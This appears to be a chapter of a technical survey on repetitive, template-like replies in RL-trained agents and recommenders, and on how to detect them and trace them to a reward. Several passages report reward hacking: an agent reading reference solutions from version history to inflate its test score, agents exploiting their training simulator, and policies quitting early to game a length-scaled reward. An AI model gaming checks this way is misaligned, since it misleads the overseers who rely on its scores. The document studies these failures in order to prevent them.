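Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, watched this kind of narrowing happen in agents built on small language models. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and then an action. The researchers used four tasks:

- In a bandit task, the model chooses once between two options with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15, while Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing.
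- In the puzzle Sokoban, the model pushes a box onto a target and cannot pull it back after a mistake.
- In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid on which only a third of its moves go in the intended direction.
- In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request.

Wang and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter models on the first three tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In each round, they sampled 16 attempts at each of eight prompts, with at most five turns per attempt. They compared GRPO, which gave every turn in an attempt the same advantage, with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy.

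Performance on the bandit task and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Before training, the model interpreted the bandit options in varied ways, for example by associating dragons with patience and strength. At step 150, the published samples all follow one pattern: "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. By step 200, the average reasoning length on the bandit task had dropped from 66 tokens to about 18.

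Picking Dragon every time is reasonable because it is the better choice on average. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not depend on the reasoning, so the model settled on one phrasing even though other explanations would have earned as much. The task has only one turn, so the way credit is assigned across turns cannot have caused this.

In one Sokoban sample, the model misdescribes the board in its first two turns, receiving a reward of −0.3 each time, and then happens to push the box onto the target for +1.0. GRPO would give the mistaken descriptions the same advantage as the successful move.

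Wang and colleagues looked for signs that come before a collapse. The most useful was the spread (standard deviation) of rewards among attempts at the same prompt. In the table, the steps for the spread and the average reward come from PPO training.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Sudden spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Reaches its low around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
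| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread narrowed about 50 steps before the collapse in two tasks but gave no warning in Sokoban. A narrow spread is also ambiguous, because an agent that succeeds at every attempt has no spread either. Entropy was a second early sign. It declined steadily when training went well, and sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied a collapse. Once the gradient spiked, training was unlikely to recover.

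The main remedy was to train only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse. The filtering helped GRPO less. Wang and colleagues kept 25% by default but warn that this may be too strict for other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also removed the KL term and raised the upper limit on how far one update can increase an action's probability, from 0.2 to 0.28. Both changes improved the success rate and delayed the collapse. This is compatible with the proof that policies without a KL term end on one option, because the proof is about variety among good answers. Wang and colleagues judged their remedies mainly by success and stability, and an agent can keep succeeding with a single phrase.

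Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per prompt while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. On a version of Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols, the model succeeded 25.4% of the time when trained with four attempts per prompt, and 20.2% when trained with 32 attempts per prompt on fewer prompts. Training on fresh attempts after every update also worked better than reusing old ones.

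### From games to conversation

The arithmetic of the softmax applies to any policy that learns from its own samples, which is good reason to expect some narrowing in dialogue agents. The step counts and percentages from RAGEN are much less likely to transfer, because the models were small and most of the tasks allowed only a few actions. The agents were also far from mastering the tasks. On Sokoban, the stabilised version of reinforcement learning reached 20.3% success, while supervised training on 1,000 solved examples reached 74.6%.

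Both training methods succeeded on WebShop, the task most like a conversation with a recommender, without the collapse seen in the puzzles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge of language and its high rewards from the start. The spread of rewards also stayed high. However, training on WebShop lasted only 100 steps instead of up to 200.

In a sample WebShop session, a half-billion-parameter model asked to find beige pillows repeats itself from turn to turn. It writes the same sentence about searching for them at turns two, three and nine, and at turn nine it clicks on black. One session isn't enough evidence that training caused this, but the behavior looks a lot like that of a recommender that repeats itself after a rejection.

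The spread of rewards would be a poor warning sign of the repetition that Zhan and colleagues saw. Eight replies can all say "[film] is a good comedy" and still earn very different rewards, because the user likes some of the films and not others. RAGEN's filter would keep that group as informative. A designer would have to measure the spread of the wording rewards separately, or compare the sentences directly.

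The reasoning in RAGEN also differs from a conversational reply because no user reads it. A reply's wording is part of the agent's action, and a user bored by repetition could reduce the agent's chance of success. Simulated users who ignore phrasing remove that difference, so the wording of an agent trained with them affects success as little as the reasoning did in the bandit task.

### Repetition from earlier training

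The film recommender and an early questioner in GuessWhat?! both repeated themselves after supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning may cause less of the repetition than people assume.

*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) surveys research up to 2022 on why dialogue models settle on a few phrases. Supervised training raises the probability of the replies that people gave, and a reply like "I don't know" is a safe guess because it fits so many contexts. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that language models assign a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so once a model starts repeating a phrase, it tends to continue. They also found that human text is less predictable than the text the models generate.

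Changing the supervised objective can reduce the problem, which is good evidence that the objective contributes to it. In an experiment described by Galetzka and colleagues, Welleck and colleagues penalised unwanted tokens, such as repeated and overused ones, during training. The number of distinct tokens in the output rose from 11,800 to 13,800, compared with 19,800 in human text.

Preference data could have a similar effect. If people who compare two replies tend to choose the more familiar one, a grader trained on their choices will give stock phrases higher scores. Reinforcement learning would then favour those phrases because they earn more reward, so the remedy would be a different grader.

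Recent studies that follow models through reinforcement learning suggest that earlier training is not the only cause of their lack of variety. Most of these studies use math problems and report Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Pass@K falls as reinforcement learning proceeds, while the model converges on fewer solutions. Lochab and colleagues cite several other studies in which accuracy on a single attempt rose while Pass@K fell. If earlier training were the only cause, variety should not decline further during reinforcement learning.

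The same studies support part of the rival explanation, because the solutions that survive tend to be those the model already favoured. In the toy experiment, the starting probabilities determined which answer became dominant, but one answer came to dominate even when those probabilities were equal. Most likely, earlier training makes some phrases more probable, and reinforcement learning then concentrates the policy on those that earn rewards. This fits the film recommender, whose stock phrases changed once it was trained on rewards.

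Mathematics results are an imperfect guide to repetitive wording because Pass@K measures how many problems a model can solve. It could fall while the wording stays varied, or hold steady while every solution opens with the same sentence. There is less evidence about wording. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which training a model to follow a set format improved its scores on school mathematics but made its output less diverse. On this basis, the survey suggests that rewards for correct formatting may narrow a model's range of expression. SimRec's bonus for properly formatted recommendations is one such reward.

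### Runs that would separate the causes

A designer can separate these causes by training several agents from the same supervised checkpoint and testing them on the same conversation openings. Each row below compares two of these agents, and the last column gives the likely cause if the agent in the first column repeats itself more.

| Version | Compared with | Likely cause of extra repetition |
|---|---|---|
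| Full reward | The checkpoint before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning as a whole |
| Full reward | Reward for success only | The reward terms for wording |
| Reward for success only | Further supervised training of the same length | The optimiser's own narrowing |
| Usual supervised data, then full reward | Data with equally common templates, then full reward | Habits from supervised training |
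| Reward from a preference-trained grader | Reward from a rule that ignores wording | The preference data |

The agent rewarded only for success must still be able to change its wording. Zhan and colleagues' test that rewarded only liked films does not meet this condition, because they froze the template writer. Every version of the agent should also sample its replies in the same way, since always choosing the most probable word can make a mild preference for certain phrases look like total collapse.

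Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the policy settles on a different phrase in each run, as in the toy experiment with equal starting probabilities, the choice of phrase is due to chance. If it always settles on the phrase that was most probable at the checkpoint, earlier training is the more likely source. If the phrase changes whenever the designer changes the word list, the reward determines which phrase is repeated, even if the optimiser would have narrowed the policy to some other phrase without that reward.

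## Detecting repetition and tracing it to a reward

A designer should start with reward logs and saved conversations, which can show whether an agent repeats itself and whether its replies depend on the user. Tests with other simulators and with people show how far to trust the agent's scores. The search for the responsible reward term should come last, because separating the causes of repetition may require training several agents, which takes more compute than the other checks.

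### Log each reward term

The total reward can rise while one of its terms falls. Suppose an agent trains on the wording rewards of Zhan and colleagues. Early in training, it makes one informative recommendation in five turns and fills the other four with varied small talk. Later, it recommends five films, using the same sentence each time.

| Reward term | Early conversation | Later conversation |
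|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1 | 5 |
| Informative words | 5 | 25 |
| Reused templates | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

The total rises by 4 points while the repetition term falls by 20. Zhan and colleagues could see this because they plotted the terms separately. With GRPO, the log should also record how much each term varies within a group.

The log also needs at least one measure that is not part of the reward. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model runs and diagnoses the reinforcement learning of another. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was learning to repair software. Over 175 training steps, its correctness reward rose from 0.834 to 0.910, but the share of repairs that passed the hidden tests fell from 24.7% to zero. The average attempt shrank from 36.5 turns to one. The correctness reward gave partial credit,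 and it probably stayed high because an unmodified program still passes many of its tests.

Even the outside measure can mislead. A 9-billion-parameter model in the same project appeared to solve 48.8% of its test tasks, but the trainer examined its commands and found that it was reading the reference solutions in the projects' version history. Without access to that history, it solved 31.0%. Somebody should therefore read a sample of complete conversations at every checkpoint, even when the curves look good.

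### Measure the text after masking the names

Distinct-n is the usual measure of variety:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Here is an invented case where it fails. In one conversation, an agent says "Groundhog Day is a good comedy with Bill Murray", "Pulp Fiction is a good thriller with Uma Thurman", "Jurassic Park is a good adventure with Laura Dern", "Schindler's List is a good drama with Liam Neeson" and "Notting Hill is a good romance with Julia Roberts". The table gives the scores for these five replies as written and after the designer replaces the names with placeholders.

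| Measure | As written | Titles masked | Titles, genres and actors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Distinct-4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Words shared with the previous reply | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| Different templates | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Without masking, the replies get the highest possible distinct-4 score, because every four-word sequence includes part of a title, a genre or a name. Masking only the titles doesn't help much, and the overlap between turns would still be below the 80% at which Li and colleagues ended a conversation for repetition. The scores drop to 0.20, the lowest possible for five replies of this kind, only when titles, genres and names are all masked.

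Masking doesn't catch small changes of wording, so the designer should also group templates that differ by only a word or two. Titles such as *It* and *Up* are also ordinary words, so it is safer to mask using the item identifiers in the agent's log than to search the text for titles. To catch rephrased questions, the log also has to record which attribute each question was about.

Common words recur more in longer texts, so distinct-n should be compared only between samples with the same number of words. Overlap should be measured against all of the agent's earlier turns, so that it catches loops like the one Li and colleagues found.

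The designer should also count how often the agent asks and how often it recommends. In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) used a language model to sort the turns of four film recommenders into chit-chat, questions about preferences and recommendations. Recommendations were the most common and questions were rare. They suspect that the earlier conversation already contained enough information for a recommendation, which would make it reasonable to ask less. A high share of recommendations therefore doesn't prove that the bonus is badly set. It is more suspicious if the share has risen since the supervised checkpoint, or if the agent keeps recommending after a rejection without asking what was wrong.

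### Let the agent continue its own conversations

Tests that score single replies to human-written conversations, like the one Zhan and colleagues ran, miss repetition across the agent's own turns, whichever measure they use. For example, two agents might each know five templates. The first picks one at random for each user and keeps it for the whole conversation, while the second uses all five in random order. Over five turns with a real user, the first would use one template and the second all five. But if the test takes one reply from each conversation, each template makes up about a fifth of both agents' replies, so both get the same scores.

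An agent tested on human-written conversations also can't copy itself, because a person wrote the earlier recommender turns. Those turns are usually varied, so the agent's stock sentence isn't there to repeat. *RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that such tests score accuracy and reply quality in isolation and neglect the interaction between agent and user.

The agent has to hold complete conversations, but if its partner is a simulated user, some of the repetition may come from the simulator. *RecUserSim* criticises single-prompt simulators for producing repetitive conversations. The designer should compute the measures on the agent's turns alone and run the supervised checkpoint with the same simulator. If the checkpoint repeats itself as much as the agent does, the reward is probably not the main cause.

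### Test whether replies depend on the input

An agent can vary its wording and still ignore the user. Suppose one agent has four templates and picks one at random each time, whatever the user has said. A second agent has the same four templates but uses each for one of four equally common kinds of user. Both agents use each template equally often overall, so the designer can tell them apart only by comparing the replies given to different kinds of user.

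Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measure this difference with mutual information. They study agents that write some reasoning before each action. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures the variety among responses to the same input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much a response reveals about which input it answers. Both agents in the example have a total response entropy of 2 bits, which is all conditional entropy for the first agent and all mutual information for the second. The two quantities define four regimes.

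| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | Diverse reasoning: varied and suited to the input | Template collapse: varied, but the same mix for every input |
| Low entropy | Compressed reasoning: suited to the input, with little variation | Low-entropy collapse: nearly one response for everything |

Both states in the right-hand column are template collapse in the broad sense, but *RAGEN-2* uses the term only for the upper one, which entropy cannot detect. A recommender that gives everyone the same sentence is in the lower state, where entropy would be low.

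Mutual information can't be computed exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take $P$ prompts with several responses to each and use the model to compute the probability of every response under every prompt. One score is the share of responses that are most probable under the prompt that produced them. If the responses don't depend on the prompt, this share falls to chance, $1/P$, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. A second score is the average difference between a response's log-probability per token under its own prompt and under the mixture of all the prompts. It approaches zero when the responses don't depend on the prompt.

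Most of the experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, trained for up to 400 updates. The seven tasks covered puzzles, mathematics, search, web shopping and programming. Without any remedy, mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Correct formatting was no better a guide than entropy, since some runs had almost perfect formatting but low mutual information.

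Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse results. The +0.39 correlation is modest, and part of it may come from the choice of runs, since some used the filtering remedy described below, which raised both mutual information and success. However, when Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but only its best and worst attempts, success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, although the mutual-information score dropped from 0.83 to 0.20. A fall in mutual information is therefore a good reason to read the responses, but not enough on its own to stop a training run.

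Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. When all the attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, the update is dominated by the KL term and the entropy bonus, neither of which reflects what the prompt requires. To test this, the researchers sorted the Sokoban prompts into four groups by how much the rewards varied and trained a separate model on each. The success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two groups with the most variation and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The mutual-information score fell steadily from 0.95 in the group with the most variation to 0.73 in the group with the least.

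Before each update, the remedy ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the filter keeps the first three. The original RAGEN filter kept a fixed share of prompts, while this one keeps fewer when only a few are informative.

With PPO, filtering raised the average of the best success rates on four tasks by 6.9 percentage points, mostly because Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, Sokoban gained 9.0 points, but the slippery-grid task Frozen Lake lost 3.0. The four GRPO changes average 2.4 points, though the published table gives 3.7. Filtering works best when prompts differ widely in reward variance. In one Frozen Lake setting where the prompts had similar variance, filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Filtering also stopped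 helping when the environment became mostly random, because the variance then reflected luck.

None of these tasks was a conversation with a user, and the measure covered reasoning that no user would read. A designer who applies it to replies again has to account for names. If the user mentions *Die Hard* and the agent answers "If you liked *Die Hard*, you will like this", the title alone identifies the conversation, even if every user gets the same sentence with a different title. A simpler test is to write pairs of openings that call for different replies, such as one from a user who loves comedies and one from a user who can't stand them, and compare the agent's replies with the names masked. The comparison should leave out greetings and goodbyes, which ought to be much the same for everyone.

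### A higher score from worse conversations

These checks are needed even when the success rate is good. In another *EvoTrainer* experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of repairs that passed the hidden tests rose from 29.71% at step 75 to 33.28% at step 125. Over the same 50 steps, the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. Chen and colleagues counted 23 degenerate attempts at the start of training and 194 at step 125.

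Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as degenerate if it ended within three turns without an edit, if it failed without any edit, or if it ran for more than 60 turns and failed. The last kind is their version of the Echo Trap from RAGEN. None of the three rules compares the text of different turns, so the count doesn't prove that the model was repeating itself, although they describe the long turns as repetitive.

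They rejected this version of the model and kept one that scored 31.49%, almost two points lower, because its behaviour was healthier. The reward log would have supported the decision, since the average training reward had fallen from 0.59 to 0.45 while the test score rose. A close equivalent of their count for a recommender is the number of conversations that reach the turn limit without a success, or in which one template fills more than half of the turns.

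### Test with other simulators

The success rate depends on the simulated user, and a policy can adapt to one simulator's behavior. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) trained one agent with each of six simulators, then tested every agent with all six. The agents usually did best with their own simulator. The agent with the best average across all six also did best with human judges, which is a good reason to test with several simulators. *ConvLab-3* (2022) similarly found that the policy trained with a rule-based simulator did well only with that simulator.

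A policy's success rate can also drop with a new simulator because the new one is harder. In *GenTUS* (2022), a policy trained with a rule-based simulator succeeded in 78% of conversations with it but only 50% with GenTUS, a simulator that generates its own replies. A policy trained with GenTUS succeeded in only 53% of conversations with GenTUS and 68% with the rule-based simulator, so most of the first policy's 28-point drop reflects the difficulty of GenTUS rather than overfitting. A fair test for overfitting compares different policies on the same simulator.

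*LOGIGEN* (2026) offers clearer evidence that an agent can exploit its simulator. Its agents were trained with one language model simulating the user and tested with another. In the setting with little randomness, the training reward stayed high, while success with the second simulator rose and then fell. A designer who saw only the training reward would have kept a worse agent. Testing every saved checkpoint with a second simulator shows when the decline begins.

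Different simulators can also rank the same agents differently. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) compared film recommenders over 100 conversations with each simulator. On one dataset, a rule-based simulator ranked the recommender IAI MovieBot last for user satisfaction, with a score of 1.5, while a language-model simulator ranked it first, with 2.5.

Some of the scores are inflated because the answer leaks into the conversation. In the study of film recommenders by Zhu and colleagues, the simulated user knew the target film's title and sometimes gave it away. In other cases the title already appeared in the human-written opening. When the researchers left out successes with a leak, the rate at which ChatGPT's first choice on ReDial was the right film fell from 22.0% to 4.4%. Another recommender, KBRD, had the target in its top ten more often than its rival BARCOR with the leaks (22.9% against 19.0%)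 but less often without them (14.3% against 18.7%). The lower figures may be too low, because this procedure removes successes with a leak but keeps failures. Even so, a designer should search the conversation for the title before counting a success.

To find the source of repetition, the designer can run the agent with a second simulator and compare the agent's most common templates across the two. If the same template dominates with both, the repetition probably comes from the agent. If it disappears with the second, the first simulator's replies may have been triggering it.

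### Test with people

Agreement between simulators is still weak evidence about people, because simulators share faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

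The simulators gave more information at once than people did, were more polite and rarely complained. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. A person might call a fee ridiculous, but a simulator would often just try another approach. Zhou and colleagues did not study repetition, but simulators that rarely complain are unlikely to object to it.

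A simulator that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic, though. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which assistants appeared to perform worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and takes this as a sign that such simulators expose hidden weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent did worse with all four specialised simulators they tested than with people, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained to simulate users but sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

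The errors can also go in opposite directions and cancel in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 online-shopping tasks on which the agent's success ranged from none to all of five simulated conversations. Its average success rate on these tasks was 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with participants in the United States, but the gaps were larger on some groups of tasks. Where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of this difference is to be expected, since five conversations are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely.

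The measured success rate also depends on who tests the agent. In the same study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the language model behind the simulated user raised the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

A language model's ratings of the conversations can't replace people's ratings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, and it gave higher ratings for how likely they were to use the agent again. Participants also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic success score counted as failures.

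Zhou and colleagues recommend testing with people on a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and checking whether they rank the agents in the same order as the simulator does. To test for repetition, people need to hold whole conversations and be free to leave. The designer can then ask them whether the agent repeated itself, and compare how often they left after a repeated template with how often they left after a new one. That comparison would also give the rate at which real users lose patience, which the designer needs to build boredom into a simulator.

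### Find the responsible reward term

Once the designer has established that the agent repeats itself, they can use the saved outputs to narrow down the cause before any new training. In a matched-output audit, the designer picks a repeated feature, such as the word "comedy", collects outputs for the same prompt with and without it, and compares their scores on each reward term. The prompt has to be the same because "comedy" comes up more often with users who want a comedy, and those users may be easier to please. If a reward term is unrelated to the feature, the outputs with the feature should score higher about half of the time.

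Matched outputs can still differ in other ways, such as length. A stricter test is to edit one output and score it again. Under the rules of Zhan and colleagues, changing "a good one" to "a good comedy" would isolate the informativeness reward. If the reward comes from a trained grader, the edits have to read naturally, because awkward wording may itself change the score.

The designer can also rescore old training data with a different reward. Before adding a reward term for following instructions, Chen and colleagues rescored saved attempts with that term included. In 45% of the groups where every attempt had earned the same reward, the rewards then differed. To trace repetition to a term, the designer would instead remove that term and count how often the highest-scoring response in a group changes.

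These audits all show which term rewards the repeated feature, but not whether the repetition would have occurred without that term. To find that out, the designer has to train again with only that term removed, which Zhan and colleagues did not do. It also helps to train with each term added alone to the reward for success. If two terms favour the same sentence, removing either one leaves the other to maintain it, so neither will appear to be the cause.

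The software agent that learned to stop after one turn shows how a good control works. Its reward multiplied the correctness score by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

so that a fast repair earned more than a slow one. Chen and colleagues trained one version with a stepped correctness score and this factor, one with a continuous score and the factor, and one with the continuous score alone. Both versions with the factor collapsed to a single turn. The version without it kept working for hundreds of steps, so the factor was almost certainly to blame, although each version was trained only once.

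The size of the factor explains why. Towards the end, attempts that stopped after one turn had an average correctness score of 0.91, which the factor left almost unchanged. A complete repair that used half of the turns received 1 × 0.85 = 0.85. By this calculation, giving up earned a higher reward than any repair that took more than 30% of the available turns. A designer who adds a length penalty to a dialogue reward can do the same calculation for the shortest possible conversation.

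### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a matched-output audit helped OpenAI trace a strange habit in its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and the repetition was noticeable only across users.

After users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was too familiar, OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher had happened to notice the word "goblin" a few times and asked for it to be included. Its use in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. A more systematic check would compare the frequency of every word and short phrase before and after training, so that nobody has to guess which word to look for.

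With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explain some of the difference, but the growth from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect that training also contributed.

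OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This reward was for a playful style, not informativeness, so the case is only analogous to the film recommender. In both cases, a reward for a broad quality favoured a particular kind of word that was easy to produce.

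The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because some of the model's outputs became examples for supervised training. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A designer who reuses an agent's conversations as training data should therefore search them for its stock phrases first, or the next version may learn the habit from them.

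OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can check it against the training data. It gives relative increases but not how common the creature words were to begin with or how much extra reward they received. It also reports no training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward. The audit is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the explanation for their spread is based on mention rates that rose together and on the examples in the supervised data.

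## Correcting the reward and the training

If an audit traces the repetition to one reward term, the designer can remove that term, as OpenAI did with the reward that favoured goblins. But often the term serves a purpose or the repetition has several causes, so the designer has to change something else. The smallest change is to add a penalty for repeated words, which requires no retraining. The largest is to replace the hand-set reward with one learned from users.

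### Penalising repeated words while the agent talks

A penalty at generation time makes the agent less likely to choose recently used words. It does not change the policy's weights, so it reduces repetition without removing the causes.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) applies such a penalty to speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The penalty covers every word among the last 512 word tokens the model has produced. It makes each of these words less likely by dividing the word's score, or logit, by a constant if the score is positive and multiplying it by the constant if it is negative. The penalty is the same no matter how many times the word appeared.

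The penalty also makes silence more likely, because it applies to words but not to the markers the model uses to stay silent. Raising all word logits by the same amount restores the total probability of speaking, but the model can still fall silent for long periods. A second correction therefore makes silence gradually less likely when neither side has spoken for a while.

The equivalent fault in a text agent would be a reply that stops too early. The 512 tokens would also cover most short conversations entirely, including the film's title, so a designer should at least exempt names and common words such as "is".

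### What counts as a repeat

Penalizing repetition in the reward changes the policy itself, because a stock sentence no longer earns the full reward every time. The designer has to decide what counts as a repeat and how far back to look for one.

The simplest rule penalises repeated words. In *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe sound recordings. Their main reward measures how well a caption matches the sound, and they deduct 0.1 for each word that repeats an earlier one in the caption. Adding this penalty to the matching reward lowered the model's fluency-error score from 0.83 to 0.08 and brought the captions closer in meaning to human ones. But the penalty also applies to words that a sentence needs twice, so over a whole dialogue it would mostly penalise length. One of their own good examples, "Wind is blowing hard and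 an aircraft engine is running", loses 0.1 for the second "is".

A rule can instead penalize only severe repetition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, trained an agent that uses image tools to answer questions about maps and pictures. Their penalty covers everything the model writes in one attempt of $T$ turns, where $T$ is at least 2.

| Repeated pattern | Penalty |
|---|---|
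| One character 50 times, or one word 20 times | −3 |
| A passage of four or more words 10 times | −2 |
| One word 10 times | −1.5 |
| One sentence 10 times | −1.5 × 2/T |
| One sentence 7 times | −1 × 2/T |

The largest penalty more than cancels the 2 points for a correct, properly formatted answer. These thresholds suit a model stuck in a loop, but they would miss the film recommender's fault, since five uses of "[film] is a good comedy" would incur no penalty even with the titles masked. Dividing by the number of turns keeps long attempts from losing too much, but it weakens the penalty for repetition across turns, which is the kind that matters in a dialogue. Seven copies of a sentence lose 1 point in a two-turn attempt but only 0.29 if the agent says the sentence once in each of seven turns. The ablations vary the optimiser, the model size and the tools but not this penalty, so its contribution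 is unknown.

*SimPOTrans* (2026), a system for translating speech as the speaker talks, compares each output with the one before it:

$$P = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\max(0,\; o_m - 0.65)$$

Here $M$ is the number of outputs and $o_m$ is the overlap in n-word sequences between output $m$ and the one before it. If the rule counted single words, the five film recommendations from the earlier test of distinct-n would stay below the threshold even with the titles masked. The overlap reaches 100% and the penalty reaches 0.35 only after the designer also masks genres and actors. Because the rule compares each output only with the previous one, it would also miss the three-line loop about names and ages.

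GRPO scores each conversation relative to the others in its group, so an all-or-nothing penalty would cancel out if every conversation repeated itself enough to exceed the threshold. A graded penalty like this one can still rank those conversations, as long as they exceed the threshold by different amounts.

For a recommender, repeating an item may be worse than repeating a phrase. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a model that can answer a problem several times. The model loses reward for repetitive answers, and the reward for a correct answer shrinks exponentially with each turn. The same scheme could penalize a recommender for suggesting a rejected film again, which SimRec does not do. Without the decay, a penalty for repeated items might encourage the agent to guess a new title every time.

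Matching by meaning catches more rewording than matching strings, but it also catches useful repeats such as confirmations, which the penalty should skip.

### How large the penalty should be

The film recommender's penalty was too small, since each repeat still earned a point. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested three penalty sizes on a related problem. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long texts, with a reward for drawing on relevant passages and a penalty for copying irrelevant ones. The average score was highest with a penalty weight of 0.3 (81.3), and it was lower with 0.1 (78.4) than with 0.5 (80.5). Without any penalty, the reward for relevant passages made the model worse, because the model could earn it by copying everything.

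Whether a model needs a penalty for repetition depends on the base model. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trains models to answer medical questions with no more reasoning than necessary. Without a penalty for repeated word sequences, Llama-3.1-8B filled its 1,024-token budget with loops and answered 13.3% of questions correctly. With the penalty, it answered 55.6% correctly and used 64 tokens on average. Qwen-2.5 models did not need the penalty, so a designer who switches to another base model should test for loops again.

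### Adding penalties during training

An agent can avoid a fixed penalty by using any wording that the rule doesn't match. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) address this by writing new penalties during training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply in counselling conversations, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. With that reward alone, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. When they trained the same kind of model to write stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

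The Dynalize method has a second language model read 32 sampled responses every five training steps, with labels showing which ones score above their group's average. The second model can then add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each habit it finds lowers the response's reward by 0.5. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled response triggers it.

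| Task | Training | Benchmark score, best checkpoint | Benchmark score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
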